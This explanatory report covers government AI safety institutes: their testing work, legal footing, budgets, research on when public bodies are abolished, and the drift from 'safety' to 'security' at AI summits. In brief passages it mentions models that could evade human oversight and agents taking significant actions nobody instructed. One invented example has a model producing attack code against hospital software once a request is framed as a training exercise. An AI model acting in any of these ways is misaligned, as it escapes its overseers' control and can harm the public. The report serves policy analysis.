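# How AI safety institutes have fared when governments changed

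## What AI safety institutes are and what it means for one to last

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots and software agents, and researches the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, and about a dozen governments now have one. Most are small units inside a ministry or a technical agency. Their names are a poor way to identify them, because governments keep changing them. The American body, the US centre for short, now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute.

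### Testing, research and guidance

Most of the testing depends on agreements under which developers give an institute's staff access to a model, often before release (pre-deployment testing). The staff give the model tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and record how far it gets. Models on public sale refuse many such requests, so testing them would measure their refusals as much as their abilities. Developers therefore often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The article covered the US centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models.

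An institute can test some models without an agreement with the developer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download and run the model. The publications list of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US centre, includes assessments of several such models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. If a model stays on its developer's own servers, an institute has to wait for the developer to give it access.

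The institutes also study testing methods and write guidance. One NIST publication argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US centre wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, sets out ten practices for developers whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. All ten are voluntary, including the ninth, which is to notify the government.

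Most institutes cannot demand a model, block a release or fine anyone. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. An AI safety institute does the equivalent of the crash test, if the developer gives it access to the model.

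AI companies do not always give safety institutes access to their models. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute was one of only a handful of organisations with pre-release access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September, although no law had changed, the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. That month the chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

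### Who can create an institute, and who can undo it

A president or prime minister can create a public body by executive decision, a minister can create a unit inside an existing agency, and a legislature can create a body by statute. These methods differ mainly in who can reverse them and how hard that is.

An American executive order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, so a later president can cancel it with a signature. Joe Biden issued one on AI safety in 2023. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it (The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026), and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office. The US institute survived the repeal because it was a unit of NIST, under the Commerce Department's authority.

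A unit inside an established agency gains some of that agency's stability. NIST dates from 1901, was created by an act of Congress and has a reputation for competence in work such as atomic clocks and encryption standards. But its legal protection does not extend to a centre that a Commerce Secretary sets up inside it, which the next secretary can rename, redirect, merge or close. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed and redirected the US institute in June 2025 without a vote in Congress. Its second name, which he announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

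The UK institute was set up on a similar basis. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three AI companies. Sunak announced the institute that November. No act of Parliament sets out its duties, so ministers largely decide what Parliament hears about them. As the responsible minister, Peter Kyle promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to keep both Houses informed of the institute's work. His successors could drop that promise more easily than a statutory duty to report.

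A body set up by statute is harder to abolish. In the United States a repeal has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In Britain a government with a solid Commons majority can usually repeal what its predecessor passed, so codification (writing an existing body into statute) protects a body less there than in the United States. A statute also doesn't guarantee that a body has a director, or that anyone listens to it, and it can restrict what the body does. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to codify the US centre that would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to lift the cap, then withdrew it.

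In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, on websites and in non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The order is probably why the US centre got its third name. If Congress had already written the centre's name into law, the centre would probably have kept it, at least formally.

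### Permission to spend and money to spend

Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation is a law that permits a body to exist or a programme to run, and it usually sets a level of spending but does not provide the money. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that normally covers a single fiscal year. The US centre has had money but no authorising law of its own.

The figures come from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). For fiscal 2026, the year to the end of September, Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the centre, a ceiling that does not by itself oblige the department to spend the full amount. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. He called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right number. If the bill became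 law at either level, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and could provide less than the law allowed, or nothing.

The think tank IFP put the centre's operating budget at $15 million, compared with the official figure of $10 million. An agency can sometimes top up a unit from its other accounts, which might explain the difference, but such money is at the agency's discretion. IFP estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year for the tasks the White House's AI Action Plan gives it on what IFP calls AI readiness.

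British budgeting has no such split. The Commons approves totals for whole departments, and ministers decide how much of a total goes to a unit within it. They can therefore increase a unit's funding quickly, and could cut it just as quickly. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the UK institute.

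### Five institutes and their leaders

The American and British entries below hold for late 2026, the other three for the end of 2025.

| Country | Founded | Host | Legal basis | Leaders served under | Present name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Announced November 2023, in operation from 2024 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Decision of the Commerce Secretary; codifying bill in the House in June 2026 | Joe Biden (Democrat), Donald Trump (Republican) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
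| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministerial decision | Rishi Sunak (Conservative), Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham (Labour) | AI Security Institute |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Fumio Kishida, Shigeru Ishiba, Sanae Takaichi (all Liberal Democratic Party) | Japan AI Safety Institute |
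| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Ministerial decision | Justin Trudeau, Mark Carney (both Liberal) | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision; an AI framework act, with effect from January 2026, provides for such an institute | Yoon Suk Yeol (People Power Party), Lee Jae-myung (Democratic Party) | AI Safety Institute |

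Two entries are uncertain: the American institute's founding date and the British institute's host department. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* dates the American institute to 2024, when it took shape, but the government had announced it in November 2023. The British entry may be out of date. The institute's website, which carries *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. However, the Commons committee addressed the AI minister in September 2026 at the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade", which suggests that Burnham has reorganised the departments.

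By the dates given, no government had abolished any of the five institutes. The only event that could count as an abolition is Lutnick's decision of June 2025, because NIST says he "re-established" the US institute as CAISI. But the body stayed in the same agency and went on testing models, so it was not terminated in the usual sense of being abolished, merged or stripped of all funding. A different party has taken power in the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Canada and Japan have only changed leaders within the governing party, which is a milder test.

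### Durability as four questions

If survival only means that the body still exists, all five pass and there is little left to explain. Durability is better understood as four things that can come apart when those in power change:

1. Does the body still exist?
2. Does it do the same work?
3. Does it have comparable money and staff?
4. Can it publish without political clearance?

An institute can keep its work and resources after a change of government but lose its freedom to publish. In an invented example, a country has an institute with 60 staff and a budget of 20 million a year. An election brings in another party, and the new minister keeps the institute's name, staff, budget and testing agreements but requires every report to pass through her office before publication. In March the institute finds that a model from the country's largest AI company will write working attack code against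 hospital software if the user phrases the request as a training exercise. The minister's office holds the report for seven months, then releases a two-page summary. Over the same period it clears a critical report on a foreign competitor's model in four days. Anyone who checked the institute's budget, organisation chart or job advertisements would conclude that the election had not harmed it. Everything the institute publishes is true, but a hospital relying on it would be badly misinformed.

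It is easy to check whether an institute still exists, but harder to check whether it still does the same work, because governments add tasks as well as remove them. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists evaluations for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. It also lists assessing the systems of foreign adversaries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An institute can keep all its old tasks and still do less of them if the new ones take up the staff's time. Budgets are similarly hard to judge, because a level budget pays for less testing as models become more capable and numerous.

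Freedom to publish is the hardest to judge from outside, because an institute may stay silent for innocent reasons, such as a developer insisting on confidentiality or the results being classified. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US centre had stopped publishing its research, and that, according to two unnamed former officials, its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The first claim seems too broad, since NIST's list of publications includes an assessment of a Z.ai model released in mid-August and the incident guidance of October. The centre seems to have stopped publishing only reports on how safely certain AI systems perform, which Congress began asking about in August. Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings, but the AP report gives no example of anyone doing so.

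Publication alone does not show that an institute can publish freely, either. In November 2026 the UK institute published a letter to Burnham, which The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that the prime minister had asked for the letter to be published, on a day when he was making the same argument to a parliamentary committee. The letter shows that the institute will put an alarming judgement in writing, but a report that embarrassed the government of the day would be better evidence of its freedom to publish.

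There is a reasonable case for giving less weight to an institute's freedom to publish. Some findings, such as a working route to a pathogen, should not be published, and an institute that briefs ministers in private may influence them more than one that issues reports. Some observers similarly told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the US centre prominence and perhaps money. They may be right about the money. That is a reason to judge resources and freedom to publish separately, since the same change could increase one and reduce the other.

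## What political science says about when government bodies are ended

All five institutes have survived, which fits an old belief that public bodies, once created, last for ever. Political scientists have argued over this belief for fifty years, mostly with American data. They have concentrated on termination because researchers can look up the year a body closed. They know much less about bodies that stay open but have their tasks changed, their budgets cut or their drafts read by a minister.

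### Counting closures

Herbert Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, checked which of the organisations inside the US executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. Of the 175 organisations, 27 had closed, or about 15%. Businesses failed at a higher rate over the same years.

David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's two lists, taken fifty years apart, miss every agency that opened after the first and closed before the second. An agency that ran from 1934 to 1946 appears in neither list, so the count over-represents durable agencies. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the cabinet departments, which may be easier to close.

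Lewis worked instead from the United States Government Manual, an official directory with an appendix of the agencies that have ended since 1933. He found 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. His article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Lewis counts a body as terminated if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change, but not if it is only renamed or moved whole into a larger agency. In the second kind of termination, the staff and some of the work carry on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it set up a Surface Transportation Board to do the commission's remaining work. So a good part of the 59% consists of organisations that ended while the government continued their work.

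By these rules, too, the US centre has never ended, though it probably wouldn't be in Lewis's data. He left out research institutions, such as the National Institute of Mental Health, and offices too small for the Manual to list. Applying his results to AI safety institutes therefore means extrapolating to smaller and more technical bodies than the ones he studied.

Other research supports his broad finding. Glor (2013) found 33 studies of how often organisations die. The highest average death rates were in the American federal government, although Glor had expected them to be in private firms.

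### The yearly risk, and what raises it

A share such as 59% mixes agencies that had fifty years in which to close with agencies that had only two. Lewis therefore estimated a hazard rate, the risk that a body ends at a given age if it has lasted until then:

$$h(t)=\lim_{\Delta t\to 0}\frac{\Pr(\text{ended by } t+\Delta t \mid \text{alive at } t)}{\Delta t}$$

Even a small yearly risk of closure builds up over time. A hypothetical body with a 5% risk each year has a 66% chance of lasting eight years (0.95^8). If the risk rises to 10% in two of those years, perhaps because a hostile government has just taken office, the chance falls to 60%. The 5% is close to the rate in Lewis's data, where 251 endings over about 6,500 agency-years come to roughly 4% a year.

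Lewis then used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much particular conditions multiply an agency's risk of being ended, without assuming how that risk changes with age. His main condition, an unfriendly president (one from a different party than the president under whom the agency began), raised the risk by about 67%. In the illustration, a 5% yearly risk would become about 8.4%, and the chance of lasting a four-year term would drop from 81% to 71%. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since an agency's defenders are more likely to control one of the two under divided government.

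A new majority in the House of Representatives had little clear effect by itself. It mattered when an agency created under one party's full control came under the other's full control. Lewis reports that this raised an agency's hazard of being ended by 236%, but he seems to have added the separate percentages, whereas effects in a Cox model multiply. Multiplying the effects gives a hazard nearly five times that of an agency under divided government with its founding parties still in place, so the 236% figure probably understates his result.

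Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as agencies created by executive action, though Kaufman had found no difference between the two. Neither a separate line in the federal budget nor a larger starting budget made a clear difference to survival in Lewis's main models, although he had expected large agencies to be safer.

These findings are correlations. Congress may write laws for bodies that already have wide support and leave presidents to create contentious ones by order, in which case some of the protection that statutes appear to give actually comes from popularity. Lewis controlled for party, war, unemployment and other factors, but had no measure of how much support each agency had when it began.

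### Young bodies and the five-year peak

Scholars have disagreed about whether agencies become safer with age. The economist Anthony Downs thought that an agency is most at risk when it is new and grows safer as it gains clients who depend on it. Under theories of agency design, by contrast, founders protect a new agency well, and its risk rises as their coalition breaks up.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that politicians learn from an agency's failures before deciding whether to close it. An agency can disappoint the people who created it by bungling its work or by pursuing its own aims. News of such failures is rare, and the model treats it as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random around a steady average rate. After one scandal, a politician cannot tell whether the agency is bad or just unlucky. Closing it is expensive and practically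 irreversible, so she waits for more evidence. Few agencies should close in their first year. Closures should then rise as evidence against the bad ones accumulates, and fall once most of the survivors are good.

Daniel Carpenter and Lewis tested this on a cleaned version of Lewis's data, which covered 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended. The risk of an agency being ended started low, peaked at about five years and then fell unevenly. When they estimated the risk for each year separately, the second and fifth years were too close to tell apart. Their concluding pages put the greatest risk at 12 years, which conflicts with their abstract, and the smooth curves they fitted peak between 5 and 12 years. A peak at about five years is the best reading, but the exact year is uncertain.

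The rise and fall in an agency's risk of being ended also does not prove that politicians are learning. Carpenter and Lewis concede that the same pattern would appear if an agency's founding coalition faded before the agency found new supporters.

They also separated the kinds of executive action that Lewis had grouped together. Compared with agencies created by a president's executive order, those created by statute had about a third of the hazard of being ended, and those created by a department's own order had about two thirds, although the second estimate is uncertain. The US centre was created by a Commerce Secretary's decision, which is closest to a departmental order.

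Agencies were less likely to be closed when the government was running a deficit, even though some politicians promise to balance the budget by closing them. Closing an agency causes disruption and requires severance pay and concessions to its supporters, and another agency usually takes over its duties and needs money for them. Deficits probably give less protection to a small testing unit, which has few staff to pay off and few outside clients to compensate.

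*After Enactment*, a 2010 article by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed federal domestic programmes set up from 1971, rather than agencies. Changes in the party make-up of Congress mattered for programmes too. They did worse when the Congress in office looked less like the one that had enacted them. Since programmes often outlive the agencies that run them, this makes it less likely that Lewis's result merely reflects reorganisations.

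### Ministers in a parliamentary system

Four of the five institutes in the table are outside the United States, and three of them (in Britain, Canada and Japan) answer to a cabinet that normally controls the legislature. Political scientists have studied Britain most closely. In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) examined 723 British arm's-length agencies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) between 1985 and 2008. They considered why governments had delegated the work, the government's political and economic position, and each agency's legal form.

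Greasley and Hanretty found that agencies meant to make regulation credible were less likely than others to end. A government that wants private companies to build power stations, for example, has to persuade them that it will not force prices down once the stations are running. Giving price decisions to an independent regulator helps make that promise believable, and closing the regulator would break it. This reason for keeping an agency applies much less to an AI safety institute, which sets no prices and issues no licences. A company that loses faith in the institute can stop sending it models.

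Britain's executive agencies run services for government departments under a chief executive. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of press attention. How well an agency had met its targets made no visible difference to whether it survived, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on departmental funding were somewhat less likely to be ended.

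In the American studies, government bodies are at risk of closure when the other party takes power. These results suggest that in Britain a new minister from the same party may also have enough reason to close a body, even if only to be seen to act.

### Insulation and reputation

Terry Moe, an American political scientist, argued in 1989 that politicians try to protect the agencies they create from their successors. They know their opponents will one day run these agencies, so they insulate them with fixed terms for leaders, detailed legal mandates and limits on whom a president may appoint or dismiss. Moe thought this explained much of the apparent clumsiness of American agencies, because structures designed to obstruct future opponents also obstruct good management. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2002) starts from the same motive,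 that officeholders who fear defeat try to make their policies outlast them.

In the same year, Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast gave a different reason for similar designs. They argued that politicians use an agency's structure to bind themselves as well as their successors, so that the groups who supported a bargain can trust it.

Both accounts depend on agency structures lasting. Lewis points out that careful design protects an agency very little if a later majority can close it, and he suggests that detailed statutory language, procedures or budget devices may work better. He examined whether insulation helps agencies last in his 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, and in a paper, *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. Carpenter and Lewis answer with a qualified yes, because some insulated agencies do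 last longer than others.

Moe and Michael Caldwell argued in 1994 that a British government has less reason to write detailed legal rules for its agencies, because a later majority can repeal them.

Carpenter's earlier explanation rests on reputation rather than law. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he studied American departments between 1862 and 1928 and argued that some bureaus, notably in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture, won freedom of action because their officials convinced many different groups that nobody else could do the job as well. Politicians then found it politically damaging to overrule them. In his account, the variety of supporters matters because a bureau with support in only one party or industry is easy to isolate.

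The Federal Energy Administration (FEA), a temporary American agency, had both kinds of protection. The government set it up to deal with the Arab oil embargo of 1973, and its founding law contained an expiry date. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) described how it became hard to abolish. Its officials warned of another embargo, presenting an emergency job as a permanent need. Congress kept passing energy laws that the FEA had to carry out, and by 1976 it was responsible for oil reserves, appliance labels and car efficiency standards. It had 46 people working on relations with Congress. Washington Monthly concluded that abolition was virtually impossible, and Congress extended the agency's life that summer, though only by 18 months.

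In 1977 Congress merged the Federal Energy Administration into the new Department of Energy. The agency's programmes continued, but the agency itself ceased to exist, even though it had fought skilfully to survive.

### Two hard cases for statutory protection

Lewis found that a statute halves the risk of termination on average, but Congress can still end a statutory body by stopping its funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created the office by statute in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technology. The office is one of the closest precedents for an AI safety institute because it was a small expert body with no power to regulate. Democrats had held the House since the office was created, but they lost it in the election of November 1994. The new Republican majority stopped the office's funding in 1995, and it closed that autumn.

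Republican leaders presented the closure as a way to cut Congress's own budget. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented the office for moving into subjects beyond its original charter, such as health care. The Democratic majority had allowed this, so the expansion put the office at risk only after Republicans took control.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could have restarted the OTA at any time by funding it. A 2019 House spending bill proposed $6 million to do so, without success. Carpenter and Lewis regard ending a body by cutting its budget as rare, and often as a first step to formal abolition, but the OTA has stayed closed without being abolished. Something similar happened to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a non-profit founded under a 1967 act. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for the corporation, and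 in January 2026 the corporation's board voted to dissolve it.

In both cases Congress used its own power over funding. In 2025 the second Trump administration went further and dismantled, or tried to dismantle, bodies whose founding laws Congress had not repealed. The table lists five prominent cases and where each stood in the courts at the end of that year.

| Body | Founding law | What the administration did | Rulings by the end of 2025 |
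|---|---|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development | 1998 act, after an executive order of 1961 | Cancelled most programmes and moved the rest to the State Department | A district judge found the dismantling probably unconstitutional in March; an appeals court suspended his order the same month |
| Department of Education | 1979 act | Cut the staff by about half | A district judge ordered the staff back in May; the Supreme Court suspended the order in July |
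| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 2010 act | Halted most work and tried to dismiss most of the staff | A district judge blocked the dismissals in March; an appeals panel ruled for the government in August; the full appeals court set that ruling aside in December and agreed to rehear the case |
| US Institute of Peace | 1984 act | Removed the board and took over the headquarters | A district judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May; an appeals court suspended her ruling in June |
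| Institute of Museum and Library Services | 1996 act | Put the staff on leave and cancelled grants | A district judge ruled the dismantling unlawful in November; the institute restored the grants in December |

District judges ruled against the administration in all five cases, and higher courts suspended three of those rulings while the lawsuits continued. The Supreme Court gave no reasons in the Department of Education case. It did not rule that a president may close a department that Congress created, and the administration's lawyers accepted that only Congress could do so. But a department that loses half its staff during a lawsuit has lost much of what the statute was meant to protect, and it would have to recruit replacements even if the challengers later won completely.

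The statutes still made a difference. Every one of these lawsuits relied on Congress having created or funded the body, and the library institute's grants came back because a judge enforced Congress's decision. If a cabinet secretary created a unit and no statute mentions it, its staff would have very little legal basis for a lawsuit. A statute gives a body more time and a legal argument. It can protect the body more if a judge acts before the staff have left, and much less if Congress itself withholds the money.

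### What this predicts for a testing institute

From January 2025 the US centre faced an unfriendly president whose party controlled both chambers of Congress, though the House had also been Republican when the institute began. Lewis also found that agencies of any origin were at greater risk under Republican presidents. Together, his coefficients put the hazard at about 3.9 times what it would have been under a Democratic president and a divided Congress. With the invented 5% from earlier, that gives a yearly risk of about 19% and a 65% chance of lasting two years. The literature therefore predicts real danger for the centre but makes survival more likely than not. The codifying bill in the House would give the centre a statute, which should roughly halve the risk. Its funding would still need a majority every year, as the OTA's did.

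Research on British agencies suggests that the British, Canadian and Japanese institutes could be at risk when a new minister arrives as well as after an election. A new prime minister from the same party could merge an institute into a body they can claim as their own, even if its test results were good. The American findings probably apply better to South Korea, which elects its president separately from its legislature.

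Most of the institutes began work in 2023 or 2024, so the five-year peak in their risk of being ended falls around 2028 and 2029. A new American president takes office in January 2029, and Britain has to hold a general election by August of that year. If Carpenter and Lewis are right about how politicians learn, politicians will by then also have seen whether an institute missed a danger or embarrassed the government.

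An AI safety institute is less likely to disappear outright than to be merged or reorganised, with its testing passed to another body, because governments rarely give up a function once they have taken it on. Changing its tasks to suit a new government does not clearly make an institute more likely to survive. Among 142 independent American agencies, those that adapted proactively were more likely to be terminated, although this may be because agencies already in trouble are the ones that try to adapt.

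A small body without a statute can most easily protect itself through its reputation. On Carpenter's account, an institute needs several kinds of supporters who value its work for different reasons, such as security agencies that use its tests, legislators in more than one party, and companies that want a trusted outside check. The risk is that one kind of supporter comes to matter more than the rest. An institute that depends on the goodwill of a few AI developers would find it hard to publish bad news about their models, but the studies of termination would still count it as having survived.

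Survival so far is weak evidence either way. At Lewis's average closure rate of about 4% a year, five bodies that have existed for roughly ten years combined would have a two-in-three chance of no closures.

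## The 2025 Paris summit and the move from safety to security

An institute without a statute depends on ministers, so their view of its purpose matters. In 2023 the British and American governments said their institutes were for safety, but by June 2025 both had removed that word from the institutes' names. The best record of how the official vocabulary changed in between is the series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. Each summit had its own title and a final text that was not legally binding.

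| Summit | Title | Main text | Who endorsed it | United States, United Kingdom, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | All three |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI | 10 countries and the EU | United States and United Kingdom |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | China |
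| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 88 countries and international organisations | All three |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The governments at Bletchley saw two sources of serious danger in the most advanced models, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). People might deliberately misuse a model, or a model might act against human intentions, which the declaration calls "issues of control". The signatories worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed bias, privacy and human rights, so "safety" was already a very broad term, and they already wanted a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. They expected to meet again at "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host used that title.

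The leaders' text in Seoul, the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024), put innovation and inclusion alongside safety in its title, but the content did not get weaker. The leaders added a statement of intent on AI safety science and agreed to launch a network of safety institutes, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. Sixteen companies promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement that was more specific than Bletchley's about the dangers, naming models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. China, which had signed at Bletchley, is not on the list of ministers in "The World and Japan" Database (2024).

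The Paris summit statement, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities. Safety appears in only one, as the fifth of seven adjectives describing good AI ("open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"). The other five priorities are access, innovation, jobs, the environment and international coordination. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' promises. The only risk they named was AI's effect on "information integrity". They did not mention weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control.

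The words "safe" and "safety" occur 15 times in the Bletchley text, six times in the Paris text and never in the declaration issued a year later in New Delhi, as Bhavsar (2026) printed it in *AI Impact Summit 2026*. Its signatories called instead for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and thinner on binding commitments. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

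Some of this drift probably has more to do with who took part than with anyone changing their mind. A text that nearly 90 governments and organisations can accept will be vaguer than one written for 29. Most of the newcomers have no company building advanced models, so they have more reason to care about getting access to AI than about testing it.

Elections don't explain the Paris agenda either. Emmanuel Macron was president of France during both the Bletchley summit and the Paris summit, which he hosted. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations that prepared the Paris summit for seven months. The group therefore started work in the summer of 2024, before Donald Trump won the American election. The hosts had already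 decided to treat safety as one subject among many. The change of government in Washington affected how the Americans behaved at the summit.

### What Vance said

JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke at the summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He began by saying that he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he dismissed as the title of an earlier conference. He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that regulation would not be excessive, that AI would be free of "ideological bias", and that it would create jobs for American workers.

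Vance's best-known line was that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that the most insistent calls for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whether a safety rule protects the public or the company requesting it. This is a reasonable worry about licensing rules that start-ups can't afford but large firms can. It has much less force against a testing institute, which imposes no rules. He did not mention the American institute.

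Vance used the word "bias" in nearly the opposite sense to the Bletchley signatories, who wanted developers to reduce bias in their systems. His example was an image generator that had drawn George Washington as a black man, and he blamed governments, companies and non-profits for pushing social agendas through AI. An institute that studied how models treat different ethnic groups would have been seen as helping to reduce bias in 2023, but could be seen as contributing to it in 2025.

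Vance did acknowledge some dangers. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that his government would stop them. DW linked his warning about cheap foreign technology to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free model had helped cut Nvidia's share price by 17% the month before. Near the end he compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a weapon "dangerous in the wrong hands" and useful in the right ones. The comparison fits misuse well but leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, because a sabre cannot act on its own.

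He finished by saying that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window, but focus matters". Press reports mostly quoted the opening, but anyone at the American institute looking for permission to continue their work could have cited this ending.

### Two refusals

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the summit statement. According to the Law Gazette, the American government never set out its reasons, and the two countries refused "apparently for contrary reasons". LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* mentioned reports that the Americans disliked some of the wording. That is plausible, because the statement emphasised inclusion and sustainability while Vance's speech had very different priorities, but it is still a guess.

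A British government spokesperson explained the decision not to sign by saying that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with "harder questions" about national security. In July 2025 a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street also told reporters the statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security". Three days after the summit, the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

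Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned the explanation, telling the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Asked on Sky News whether Britain was siding with the new American administration, the minister Alex Norris said no.

The British complaint was accurate, because the Paris text has nothing on national security. But Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which has nothing on it either and is no clearer about global governance. The New Delhi text's mentions of security concern "security in AI systems", which seems to mean protecting the systems themselves. The biggest difference between the two occasions is that the United States signed in New Delhi but not in Paris. This makes Britain's official reason look incomplete, though it doesn't prove that Britain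 was following Washington in 2025, since the government may simply have lowered its expectations of summits.

### How hosts and researchers saw the result

Macron wanted the summit to focus on innovation, investment, the environment and access to AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), and it did. He called for less red tape but still argued for "trustworthy AI". The signatories announced a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They said no earlier summit had discussed AI and energy.

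Safety researchers were disappointed. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety that grew out of Bletchley, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both said the summit had missed an opportunity. Bengio said leaders needed to take the major risks much more seriously. Their complaint was mainly about the hosts' agenda, and would have applied even if Vance had not attended and both governments had signed.

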